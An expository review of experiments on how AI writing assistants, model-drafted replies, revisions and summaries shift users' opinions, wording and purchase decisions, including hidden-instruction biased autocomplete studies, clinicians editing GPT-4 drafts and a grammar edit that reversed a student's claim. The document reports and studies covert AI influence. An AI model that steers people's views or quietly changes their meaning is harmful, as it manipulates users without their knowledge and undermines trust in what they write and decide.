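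After the writing task, participants answered a survey that included the question "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" The researchers did not put this question first, so that its purpose would be less obvious. In the group without an assistant, 35 percent answered yes, compared with 45 percent of those who had written with the favourable assistant. The favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. Opinions moved less than half as far as the writing did, so many participants evidently wrote things they didn't fully adopt.

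Participants could have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, but only about 14 percent guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions, and most had not noticed that it took sides. Its suggestions seemed unbalanced to 10 percent of participants whose view it supported and 30 percent of those whose view it opposed. More than half of the latter still called it balanced and reasonable. The division between these groups is slightly imprecise because the researchers asked about prior opinions only at the end, when the assistant had already affected the answers a little.

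The groups differed from the first sentence in how far their writing leaned towards the assistant's view, and the gap stayed about the same after that. If good arguments had gradually persuaded people, the gap should have widened. A steady gap is easier to explain if the suggestions influenced which thought came next, as the replay interviews also indicate.

### Policy questions, reading without writing, and warnings

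Jakesch and colleagues had chosen the question of whether social media is good for society partly because many people have no firm view on it. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) moved on to political questions in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances*. The paper reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. The researchers preregistered both, publishing their analysis plan before collecting the data.

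In the first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, and some saw suggestions of about 24 words each from GPT-3.5 in favour of testing. A third group had no assistant but read a list of the model's arguments before writing. Afterwards everyone rated their agreement with standardised testing from 1 to 5, with questions on unrelated issues mixed in to disguise the purpose.

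People who wrote with the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position than those who wrote alone, a noticeable difference on a scale with four steps between the extremes. For example, nearly half of the group may have answered one step higher than they otherwise would have, or everyone may have become a little more favourable.

People who read the list changed their views less than people who wrote with the suggestions. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the effect comes partly from writing with the suggestions, not only from learning new arguments. The comparison supports this but doesn't isolate it, because the groups also differed in other ways. The list appeared once, before people began, while the suggestions kept appearing during the task, fitted what the person had just typed, and were fresher in memory when the survey started. Showing the list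 one item at a time during pauses in writing would have been a closer comparison.

About 30 percent of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their views still moved toward its position. This is the clearest evidence that reading suggestions can be enough to shift people's views. It needs some care because these people were not randomly assigned to refuse the suggestions. But in the earlier experiment, the people who accepted little were mostly those who disagreed with the assistant. If the same was true here, those who refused started out further from its position than the average participant, and comparing them with people who wrote alone would understate how far they moved.

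The 1,097 participants in the second experiment had stated their opinions weeks earlier, so the researchers could measure how far each person's views moved. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas. The assistant now ran on GPT-4. It leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms and conservative on the other two, according to Cornell University's press release, *AI assistants can sway writers’ attitudes, even when they’re watching for bias* (2026). People who wrote with the assistant moved towards its side, while the opinions of those who wrote alone stayed the same. The shift appeared among people of different political leanings.

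Participants again noticed little. Roughly three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", as Science News reports in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. The researchers therefore expected a warning to help, so they told some participants about the bias before the writing task and others straight after it. Neither message reduced the shift. With 1,097 people spread over four topics and several conditions, the study could have missed a small benefit, but it would probably have detected a warning that removed most of the effect.

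This matters for whether the shift is a bias or a reasonable response to new information. Someone who reads a good argument for the first time should perhaps change their mind a little, but if they know the source shows only one side, they should allow for the missing arguments. Participants who had read the warning had reason to do this, yet their opinions moved as far as those of participants who thought the assistant was balanced. That makes it less convincing that the shift was a reasonable response, although participants may not have learned from a brief notice how strong the bias was or which arguments were missing.

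Reactive writing may explain why the warning failed. A warning tells people to judge the suggestions more strictly, but it doesn't bring back any idea the suggestions interrupted. The later message appeared only after people had written the one-sided text.

The experiments can't show how the suggestions change opinions, as lead author Sterling Williams-Ceci told Dolan. People may dislike a mismatch between what they wrote and what they think, and change their opinion to fit. They may infer their opinion from what they find themselves writing. Or the assistant's arguments may come to mind more easily when people answer the survey. This third explanation closely resembles the selective-recall theory of anchoring, which has done badly in later tests with numbers. It is the simplest one for people who accepted no suggestions, but the other two could also apply to them, because a suggestion can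 change the words people type themselves.

### How long the shift lasts, and for whom

Both teams measured opinions within minutes of the writing. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift was "likely transient" and no larger than the shifts people ordinarily experience from advertising. The second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues also measured opinions weeks before the writing, but not weeks after it, so it shows that opinions changed but not whether the change lasted. No published study seems to have followed writers up after a week or a month. It is also unknown whether repeated use adds to the effect. The opinions of someone who sees suggestions every working day might shift further, or the person might learn to ignore the suggestions.

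The participants may have been unusually easy to influence. Jakesch and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, and paid them $1.50 for a task of about six minutes. Nobody would read their posts in a real discussion, and the researchers chose the topic. Someone who writes to their member of parliament about fracking has usually thought about the issue already and cares how the letter turns out. The larger effect on fast writers suggests that low effort contributed to the result, but slow writers were also affected, so low effort doesn't fully explain it.

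The main results also come from closely connected researchers. Maurice Jakesch, Advait Bhat and Mor Naaman co-wrote all three papers on social media and policy opinions. The 1,291 logged sessions come from the 2023 experiment, so they help explain its result but don't independently confirm it. The 2026 experiments are a proper replication with new data, though by much the same team.

Other researchers have mostly studied stereotypes rather than policy opinions. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) tested 123 students in a supervised university laboratory. Each student wrote a career plan for a person described in a short biography, and the biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. Some students wrote alone, while others consulted a chatbot at least three times, which is a different kind of help from an inline suggestion but raises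 a similar question. The researchers measured the share of sentences that described the person as independent, ambitious or successful, then calculated the gap by subtracting the share for women from the share for men.

Students who wrote alone produced a gap of 0.117. The gap was 0.242 with a chatbot that had a hidden instruction to favour stereotypical careers, and 0.032 with one instructed to avoid stereotypes. The chatbot that favoured stereotypes widened the gap almost entirely by weakening the descriptions of women. The exact sizes are uncertain because there were only about 20 essays for each combination of gender and condition. Still, the pattern matches the opinion studies, even though a different team ran this study and the participants were students rather than online panel workers.

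### An ordinary assistant with a mild slant

None of these assistants was ordinary. Even the better-behaved chatbot in the career experiment had a special instruction. *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models* (Wambsganss, Su and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing standard suggestions. In it, 231 students wrote reviews of a business plan in German, some with next-sentence suggestions from GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and some with other help or none. The reviews written with suggestions showed no more gender bias than the others.

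The suggestions themselves contained no measurable gender bias either, so the study can't show that the students would have resisted biased ones. It does show that a biased model need not make biased suggestions. Tests of GPT-2's internal word associations found significant bias, but this bias did not appear in the sentences it proposed for this task. Predicting how an assistant will affect its users therefore requires examining the suggestions they see.

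Baumler and Daumé had 414 participants write seven short stories each on a smartphone, most of them with a keyboard that suggested up to three next words. For some stories the suggestions favoured stereotypes, such as by making a president a man, and for others they consistently went against them. In some scenarios, the anti-stereotypical suggestions led people to write significantly more anti-stereotypical stories. But participants overrode these suggestions much more often than the stereotypical ones, and anti-stereotypical stories did not become the majority in any scenario.

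The effect may be weaker partly because a single-word suggestion leaves more of the sentence to the writer than a 24-word phrase does. Baumler and Daumé cite work by Dhillon and colleagues in which paragraph-length suggestions influenced people's stated opinions more than shorter ones. The other likely reason is that people have firm habits about who is a president in a story. Writers will put up little resistance to an assistant that follows such a habit, so its slant will also be harder to detect in what they write.

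Liu, Lee and Bai found in *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (2026) that changing people's words is easier than changing their decisions. In their preregistered experiment, 672 people read equally strong résumés from two applicants for a financial analyst job, Jennifer and John, and wrote an evaluation of each. They could request short phrases from an AI assistant. Its phrases about John were always neutral, while its phrases about Jennifer stressed competence for one group, stressed warmth for another, and were neutral for a third.

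When the suggested phrases were about competence, competence words made up about 3 percentage points more of Jennifer's evaluation. Participants then rated her as more competent, and the gap between her proposed salary and John's disappeared. They were also less likely to say they would enjoy working with her. Hiring choices did not change significantly, and John remained the favourite in every group. Participants could see their own evaluations while they gave the ratings, so some may have based their ratings on what they had written. The same could happen in real hiring, since committees often have the interviewer's notes in front of them when they decide.

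A rough calculation suggests how much a milder slant might shift opinion. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, 86 percent of the complete sentences that the model suggested supported its assigned side and 8 percent were balanced. At most 6 percent supported the other side, so the assigned side led by about 80 percentage points. If an ordinary assistant suggested 55 percent of its sentences for one side, 35 percent for the other and 10 percent balanced, the lead would be 20 points, a quarter as large. If the effect shrank in proportion, the shift in opinion would fall from about 0.2 standard deviations to 0.05, and the rise in people who answer yes from 10 percentage points to 2.5.

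Researchers would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.05, while Jakesch and colleagues had about 500. A null result from an experiment of the usual size would therefore be weak evidence that a mild slant has no effect. But the assumption that the shift is proportional to the strength of the slant is a guess, because none of these opinion experiments varied that strength. Liu and colleagues also found no sign that people's decisions changed more when they saw or accepted more suggestions.

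An effect too small to notice in one person can still matter if millions use the same model. Naaman told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election. A shift of 2.5 points among a million writers would be 25,000 people. But to change an election, the shift would have to last until the vote, affect votes as well as survey answers, and not be cancelled out by assistants that lean the other way. The first two conditions are untested. As for the third, different companies' models often give similar answers, so their effects may not cancel out.

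In early trials, Jakesch and colleagues found that their model stopped supporting its assigned side when participants argued strongly for the other, and they had to repeat the hidden instruction to prevent this. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction and will tend to follow the writer, so its own slant should matter most in the opening sentence, before the writer has taken a position. After that, it mostly supplies more arguments for the writer's view. A person who begins by criticising fracking will get further criticisms, which may feel like independent agreement, much as a suggested price did when the model repeated it with new reasons.

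In everyday writing, the ideas an assistant suggests may matter more than the side it takes. A model can be balanced on whether social media is good or bad and still suggest the same few topics to everyone, just as most recent models compared time to a river. The experiments on slanted assistants give reason to expect these topics to end up in the text, because the assistants' topics spread even into the words people typed themselves. There is also some direct evidence that Indian writers who were shown AI suggestions moved towards Western styles. In the email to the client, the suggestion "by the end of the week" expresses no opinion, but it turns the rest of the sentence into a promise about a date, when the manager may have been about to explain why the report was late.

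## Drafts and rewrites: when the model's text is the starting point

An inline suggestion fills in part of a sentence, and the writer still chooses what to write about next. But when the project manager opens the model's complete draft of a reply to the client, its topics, order and tone are already set, and the manager's remaining job is to find faults in it.

People will keep most of the sentences in a model's draft, because keeping a sentence takes less effort than replacing it. A manager can check "We will send the report on Friday" by looking at the calendar, but to replace it, the manager must also decide what to promise instead and how to word it. Someone with forty emails to answer will keep many sentences that are merely acceptable.

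Omissions are harder to fix, because the manager has to reread the client's email and check each question against the draft to notice that the answer about the invoice is missing. That takes nearly as much attention as writing the reply.

### Doctors who edited a model's replies

The best evidence on drafts comes from doctors' replies to patients, which researchers have studied in experiments and in working hospitals. In *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) gave six radiation oncologists in Boston questions from invented cancer patients. GPT-4 had written the 100 cases, and an oncologist had corrected them. Each doctor answered 26 questions unaided, then edited GPT-4's draft answers until they were fit to send.

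The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. Since the doctors had first answered alone, these averages give a rough weight of advice for length of (160 − 34) / (169 − 34), or about 0.93, which is about three times the usual weight. The comparison is a little unfair because the doctors were told to edit the draft, whereas a person who receives advice about a number still has to supply the final number. But drafts and advice also differ in this way in ordinary use.

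Longer replies aren't necessarily worse, and 34 words is short for a worried patient. But the content also changed. Compared with the doctors' own replies, the drafts more often included an explanation of the condition, self-care suggestions and advice on what to do if things got worse. They less often included instructions to come in, urgently or otherwise, or the doctor's next steps. Across ten categories of content, the edited replies differed clearly from those the doctors wrote alone, but not significantly from the drafts.

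Suppose a patient reports new breathlessness. A doctor's unaided reply might be two sentences long and include "Please come in today." A language model's draft might explain four possible causes, recommend rest and list warning signs. Every sentence could be correct, so a doctor who checks the draft only for mistakes could miss that it leaves out the most important instruction, to come in that day.

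In 11 of 156 ratings, the doctors judged that a draft risked severe harm if nobody edited it, and in one that it risked death. Most of these drafts misjudged how urgent the situation was or failed to convey it. The number of dangerous drafts may be below 11, because 56 drafts had two raters. The ratings cover only the unedited drafts, so they don't show how many of the dangers the doctors removed by editing.

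Doctors also agreed more with each other after editing. Chen and colleagues measured agreement on content with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. It rose from 0.10 for unaided replies to 0.52 for edited drafts. The researchers suspect that doctors were adopting the model's assessment instead of using the model to phrase their own. Part of the rise could also come from the drafts' length. Two doctors who write 34 words each will leave out different things even if they agree about the patient, and a long draft that covers everything would remove those differences. This wouldn't explain a loss of instructions to come in, though, since the doctors included those when they wrote alone.

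### Drafts in working hospitals

Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians at a university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, for 16 weeks in 2024. Unlike the Boston doctors, these clinicians were answering real patients and could discard the draft. For each message, they saw the patient's question and a GPT-4 draft, and could start from the draft or from a blank reply.

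They chose the draft for 529 of 919 messages, or 58 percent, but in 302 of those cases the reply they sent matched less than a tenth of the draft. Only 227 replies, a quarter of all messages, kept at least a tenth. The table gives the median for each group.

| What the clinician did | Messages | Words in draft | Words sent | Seconds before starting the reply | Seconds writing | Seconds in total |
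|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started from a blank reply | 390 | 49 | 34 | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| Started from the draft, kept less than a tenth | 302 | 50 | 37 | 54 | 100 | 171 |
| Started from the draft, kept a tenth or more | 227 | 53 | 54 | 53 | 74 | 153 |

The drafts were similar in length across all three groups, but replies were about 20 words longer when clinicians kept a substantial part of the draft. This fits the Boston result, although clinicians may have kept drafts mainly for questions that needed a longer answer.

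Clinicians who kept much of the draft wrote for 14 seconds less than those who started from a blank reply, but they took 19 seconds longer to begin, and the total times did not differ significantly. Those who started from the draft and then replaced nearly all of it wrote for 100 seconds, compared with 74 for those who kept more. Once a clinician has read the draft, keeping much of it therefore seems quicker than replacing it, although harder questions could also explain some of the difference.

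In the group that kept a tenth or more, the median score on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap, was 0.86, so about 86 percent of the draft's words also appeared in the reply. The group by definition contains only replies that resembled the draft, so this is weak evidence of light editing overall. Overlap is also a poor guide to how much the advice changed. Replacing "next week" with "today" changes only two words in a fifty-word reply, but it may be the most important correction a doctor makes.

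One published exchange shows a doctor using a draft well. A patient who had had norovirus was due to send in a stool sample. The draft advised waiting three weeks after the symptoms, because the virus can stay in the stool that long. The doctor kept this explanation but recommended waiting four weeks. The doctor also added the name of the test (which looks for bowel inflammation), good wishes, and an explanation of what would follow if the result was high. The doctor may have used the draft's three weeks as an anchor and adjusted from it, or four weeks may be the doctor's usual advice.

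Other hospitals have found less use of drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. In three trials with real messages, clinicians used 12, 17.5 and 20 percent of the drafts, and in one of those trials they sent only 2.6 percent with little or no editing. In another study, examples showed physicians keeping the pleasantries and rewriting the medical substance, so the model influenced the framing more than the advice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 studies of drafted replies and also found that adoption was low and nearly all drafts needed editing. The two reviews share authors and many of the same studies, so the second adds only a little independent support.

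These results suggest that a draft is a weak default when a blank reply is one click away and the reader is an expert who knows the patient. The results may not last, because clinicians ignored the drafts partly because they were poor. In the trial where use began at 17.5 percent, it had risen to 35.8 percent by the follow-up, after nurses joined and the developers changed the prompts. Better drafts will contain fewer obvious errors, which is good for patients, but those errors also prompt busy doctors to stop and reread the question.

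*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether editing under time pressure removes errors. For each of 100 hospital stays, residents (doctors in specialist training) read the patient's record for ten minutes and then had three minutes to improve each of two accounts of the stay. A tool built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written one account and the patient's own doctors had written the other, but the residents didn't know which was which. The ten residents in the study changed 31.5 percent of the model's text and 44.8 percent of the doctors'.

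Senior doctors then compared the edited accounts and found the ones drafted by the model more complete. But the accounts drafted by the patient's doctors were freer of false or invented statements in 52 of 200 comparisons, while the model's were freer of them in 19. Most of the differences were slight. Some errors came from the tool's design, since it worked from summaries of summaries and confused the order of events. Still, the residents had just read the record when they edited the drafts, and more errors survived in the model's drafts, which needed less editing.

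### When the model revises a person's own text

A model might have less influence when it revises a draft, because the writer has already chosen the topics and the argument. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, using 86 essays for or against self-driving cars. University students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised them after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the first versions to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku with five instructions: revise generally, make minimal edits, correct the grammar, complete the essay from its opening, or expand it. They could then compare each model's revision with the student's own.

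The researchers used embeddings to measure how far each revision moved an essay. The students' own revisions moved their essays a short way in many directions. The models' general revisions moved them further, and nearly all in the same direction, into a region that contained no student essays. The researchers interpreted this as a drift towards support for self-driving cars.

The models also replaced more of the vocabulary. They cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent in general revisions and used at least 57 percent more adjectives, while the students changed the share of any type of word by less than about 5 percent. As the models used "I" and "my" less, they replaced arguments from experience with general ones.

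Abdulhai and colleagues report that even minimal edits changed the meaning a good deal, but their result is better evidence about rewrites than about light edits. The instruction labelled "minimal" was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," which a model could follow while rewriting every sentence. Claude even replaced more vocabulary under this instruction than when it had to revise the essay generally. With the expert's comments in the prompt, the shift in meaning under the "minimal" instruction was 0.225 for Claude, 0.294 for GPT-5 mini and 0.312 for Gemini. When the models had to expand the essays, which invites new material, the figures were 0.199, 0.383 and 0.354.

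The request to revise for grammar is a fairer test, and it produced much smaller shifts of 0.039 for Gemini and 0.051 for GPT-5 mini on the same scale. These are between an eighth and a sixth of the figures for "minimal" edits. The shifts were larger when the models were also given the expert's comments. With another embedding model, grammar edits moved the essays by 0.010 to 0.013 without the comments, but by 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini with them. The comments discussed claims and evidence as well as wording, so the models had some reason to change the content. Without comments, a request to correct the grammar seems to change most essays only slightly.

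### A grammar edit that reversed a claim

A revision can change a text's meaning even when the average shift is small. One student ended a paragraph with a cautious judgement against self-driving cars, and Claude revised it for grammar. The table compares the two versions of the sentence part by part.

| The student's sentence | Claude's edit | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" | The student thought the disadvantages were at least as great as the advantages. The edit has it the other way round. |
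| "perhaps America is not ready" | "America is not ready" | A tentative conclusion became a firm one. |
| (nothing) | "until we can implement them efficiently" | A doubt about whether to adopt the cars became a matter of timing. |

The edited sentence no longer makes sense as an argument, because it gives a reason in favour of the cars and then concludes that the country isn't ready for them. A student who checks it for grammar would find nothing wrong. It reads fluently and keeps the original topic and the phrase "do not outweigh". The expert's comments might have prompted the new ending, but they are unlikely to have prompted the reversal.

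An embedding would probably miss the reversal as well, since the two versions share a topic and many words. Embedding distance is an imperfect measure of changes in meaning, because it can be large when a model has changed only the style and small when it has reversed a claim. Abdulhai and colleagues chose this sentence as an illustration and don't report how often such reversals happen, so it shows only that a grammar edit can change a claim.

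In another of their examples, the loss is easier to overlook. A student listed four objections to self-driving cars, including that they would still have accidents and would take business from other industries. The student granted that both sides made valid points but still favoured the cars. GPT-5 mini kept that conclusion but replaced the four objections with a remark that the technology was imperfect and would need development and regulation. The student would recognise the conclusion and might not notice that the objections were gone, but a reader who was unsure about the cars would have wanted them.

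### Essays written with a chatbot available

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 people to write without a language model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini as they liked. Twelve of the 55 refused to let it write any of their essay. The researchers classed those 12 and 16 others who generated less than 40 percent of their text with it as light users, and the remaining 27 as heavy users.

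The headline result is that heavy use raised the share of essays that stayed neutral on the question by 68.9 percent, based on a comparison of 27 heavy users with 45 people who had no model. The increase is relative, so if 20 percent of the people without a model had stayed neutral, about 34 percent of the heavy users would have; if 40 percent had, about 68 percent would have. In a group of 27, each essay counts for nearly 4 percentage points, so a handful of essays could change the figure considerably. Another language model, GPT-4o, classified the essays as neutral or not.

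The heavy users chose how much to use the model. Abdulhai and colleagues divided the 55 people who could use it according to how much each had done so. They made this division before analysing the essays, which prevented them from picking a convenient one afterwards but doesn't make the groups comparable. People with no firm opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let a model write the essay, and they might have written a neutral one anyway. The randomised comparison would be between all 55 and the 45 people who could not use the model.

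The same problem affects the reassuring result that light users' essays resembled those of people without a model. Light use may be harmless, or the people who wanted to write their own essays may have had more to say. One light user's essay suggests that advice can also soften a claim. The participant first wrote that "you can clearly see that money is not a necessity for happiness". After asking the model for suggestions, they changed this to the model's wording, "in this sense, money is not strictly necessary for happiness". The participant read and accepted the change, so they may consider it an improvement, but the new claim is weaker than the original.

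Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without a model rated theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied. People can evidently notice that a text doesn't sound like them and still see no reason to change it, as one would expect with an acceptable default.

### Personal stories in a common style

In a personal story, wording such as "I can't stop crying" is part of what the author wants to convey. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revise 300 personal stories from sources including Reddit posts and oral histories. Each model revised every story under three instructions: improve it while preserving its meaning, improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, and simply rewrite it. He then counted 13 stylistic features, such as contractions, commas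 and first-person pronouns.

When the three models were asked to improve the stories, each of the 13 features changed in the same direction for all three. Contractions fell by 31 percent and first-person pronouns by 9 percent, while the number of commas per story rose from about 8 to 13. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26 to 72 percent. A plain request to rewrite, without the word "improve", had almost the same effect.

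Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average size of the changes by 32 percent. The request was most effective at limiting additions, and roughly halved the increase in emotional words. It did little to prevent deletions, and reduced the loss of first-person pronouns by only 10 to 15 percent.

The embeddings of the original and revised stories had an average similarity of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for unrelated stories, so Van Nuenen concludes that the revisions mainly changed form rather than content. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, reached a similar conclusion from more than 880,000 texts. When models polished people's writing, the core content survived, but the complexity of the writing varied 21 to 50 percent less.

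This seems to contradict Abdulhai and colleagues, but the tasks were different. A story can lose its contractions and still describe the same events, but adding or removing a single "perhaps" or "not" can change the claim an argument makes. The similarity scores for the stories could also miss a sentence whose meaning was reversed.

Some of the changes van Nuenen measured affect what the author tells the reader. The revised stories contained fewer causal words such as "because" and "therefore", more abstract nouns such as "situation" and "realization", and more phrases such as "looking back". For example, a tenant might write about a landlord, "I stopped answering his calls because he shouted at my son." A revision might read, "Looking back, the situation had become difficult, and I stopped answering his calls." The events are nearly the same, but the revision leaves out the tenant's reason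 and the claim that the landlord did something wrong. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice did not stop the decline in causal words.

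## Summaries: what is left out and how the rest is worded

A student can compare a model's revision with the essay they wrote, but most people who read a summary have never seen the original, and many want the summary so that they don't have to read it. They can't tell whether a clear summary is also faithful to the original.

Suppose a customer writes, "These headphones sound superb and feel comfortable. The battery lasts five hours. The left earpiece died after three weeks, and the seller refused a refund." Shortening this review with a model involves choosing what to keep, what to put first and how to word it. Each row of the table shows the effect of one of these choices.

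| Operation | Possible summary | Effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | "Superb sound, comfortable, five-hour battery." | The reader doesn't learn that the headphones broke. |
| Ordering | "Left earpiece died after three weeks, no refund. Superb sound, comfortable, five-hour battery." | The reader has all the facts but meets the failure first, and may care less about the sound. |
| Rewording | "Superb sound, comfortable, five-hour battery, some concerns about durability and service." | The reader learns of a problem but not how serious it was. |

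Choosing what to include in a summary filters the source, rewording that material frames it, and putting one point first can anchor the reader on it. A real summary usually involves all three, so researchers often can't tell which one changed a reader's mind.

### How often the tone changes

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had models summarise 1,000 news interviews from the broadcasters NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers then calculated how often the two labels differed:

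framing-change fraction = summaries with a different label from their source / all summaries

To measure emphasis on the opening, they cut each source into three equal parts and compared the summary's embedding with that of each part:

primacy score = summaries whose similarity to the beginning exceeds their similarity to the middle by more than 0.05 / all summaries

A summary with a similarity of 0.90 to the beginning and 0.84 to the middle would count, but one with 0.90 and 0.86 would not. Alessa and colleagues added two of the models in the table, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, in reply to a peer reviewer.

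| Model | Tone changed, reviews | Tone changed, news | Primacy, reviews | Primacy, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

Different versions of the paper report different headline rates because two models were added to the first four. The first four changed the tone in 21.86 percent of cases on average. The average for all six is 26.42 percent, the figure in the published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025). The university's press release gives this as 26.5 percent. Adding the two models also raised the average primacy score from 5.94 to 10.12 percent.

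All six models are small or old by 2026 standards, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current assistants. But the two newest models in the table changed the tone of news more often than the older ones, so newer models don't necessarily do better.

Some of the measured changes may be errors by the judge. GPT-4o-mini's label matched the customer's star rating for 92 percent of 500 reviews. If it mislabeled 8 percent of reviews and 8 percent of summaries independently, about 15 percent of pairs would get different labels even if every summary were faithful. That is roughly the rate measured for GPT-3.5 and the two Llama models on reviews. The errors are probably not independent, because a summary repeats much of its source, so they should produce fewer false changes than this. They could still account for a good part of the lowest rates in the table, though not for Phi-3's 34.5 percent.

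Few summaries turned a positive text negative or a negative text positive. Among the first four models, at most 4 percent of review summaries and 0.8 percent of news summaries did. The most common change in reviews was from positive to neutral, at 6 to 7 percent for three of the models and 21 percent for Phi-3. In news, it was from negative to neutral.

Leaving out details can change a summary's tone, as one published example shows. A customer liked a tablet's apps, speed and low weight and enjoyed it "most of the time", but was returning it because it had too little storage. GPT-3.5's summary kept the praise for the apps and most of the complaints, but left out the speed, weight and general enjoyment. The judge labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. A person might well have written a similar summary, since the customer did return the tablet.

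A peer reviewer objected that the study had no human-written summaries for comparison. Alessa and colleagues replied that people could never summarise at this scale, so what matters is whether the models' changes are acceptable. This is a fair point about whether to use the models, but it doesn't show whether they distort more than a person would. The senior reviewer also doubted their assumption that every part of an interview matters equally, since summarising would be pointless if it did. A high primacy score may therefore partly reflect sensible selection.

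### What a rosier summary does to a purchase

To test whether such changes affect decisions, the same team showed 70 people either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or model-written summaries of those reviews. Participants said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases after reading the summary and in 52 percent after reading the original, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*. They were also willing to pay 4.5 percent more after reading the summary.

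The press release says that customers were "32% more likely to buy", but 32 is the gap in percentage points. Relative to 52 percent, that is an increase of about 62 percent. Participants chose between two manufacturers of each product, according to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy*, so 52 percent is close to an even split.

The researchers chose products for which the model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary, so the result shows that a badly distorted summary can change a choice, but not that summaries in general increase sales. Among the first four models, only about 4 percent of review summaries changed in this direction. If each of those raised purchases by 32 points and the other summaries had no effect, the average rise would be about 1.3 points. Even that may be too high, because about 7 percent of summaries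 by GPT-3.5 and the Llama models, and 23 percent of Phi-3's, made a positive review neutral or negative, which might reduce purchases.

The experiment also had no group that read an accurate summary, so some of the gap could come from brevity rather than tone. A long review full of complaints is tiring to read, and a short text might make any product look simpler to own.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested tone and order separately. In their preregistered experiment, 278 people rated four products, such as a camera and a dog leash, on a five-point scale. Participants saw the product description first, then an AI summary and four customer reviews, in either order. The researchers wrote positive and negative versions of each Amazon summary by hand, changing "fast" autofocus to "slow", for instance, while keeping the same features in the same order.

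The summary moved attitudes an average of 0.64 points in its direction. By the study's estimates, a negative summary lowered the rating by about 1.5 points if it came before the reviews and 0.6 if it came after. A positive one raised it by about 0.3 if it came before and 0.15 if it came after. Positive summaries may have had less effect partly because people already liked the products from the descriptions, which left little room for ratings to rise.

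Customer reviews were about as influential whether people saw them before or after the summary, and when the two conflicted, people followed the reviews more. Participants also rated the reviews as more helpful, even though a summary they saw first sometimes influenced them more. Amazon places its summary at the top of the review section, so customers can correct a wrong first impression only if they read on.

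### Evidence from real shops

The best evidence from actual purchases comes from a randomised trial of 152,634 users on an Asian car marketplace. Choi, Ghose and colleagues report it in *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, a study presented at a conference of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Users saw either no review summary or one of six versions. Three versions listed strengths and weaknesses, and three listed only strengths. Within each set, one version carried an AI label, one a human editor's label and one no label. The table shows five of the seven groups, each with about 22,000 users.

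| Summary on the page | Dealer appointments, per car viewed | Purchases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49% | 60 |
| Strengths and weaknesses, no label | 2.51% | 70 |
| Strengths and weaknesses, AI label | 2.97% | 38 |
| Strengths only, no label | 2.70% | 85 |
| Strengths only, AI label | 2.47% | 87 |

An unlabelled balanced summary did about as well as no summary. Leaving out every weakness, a pure case of selection, raised appointments by about 8 percent compared with the balanced version. Purchases rose from 70 to 85, but that could be chance. These effects are much smaller than the 32-point gap in the purchase experiment, probably because a car on this site costs about $62,000 and buyers have other sources, including the dealer.

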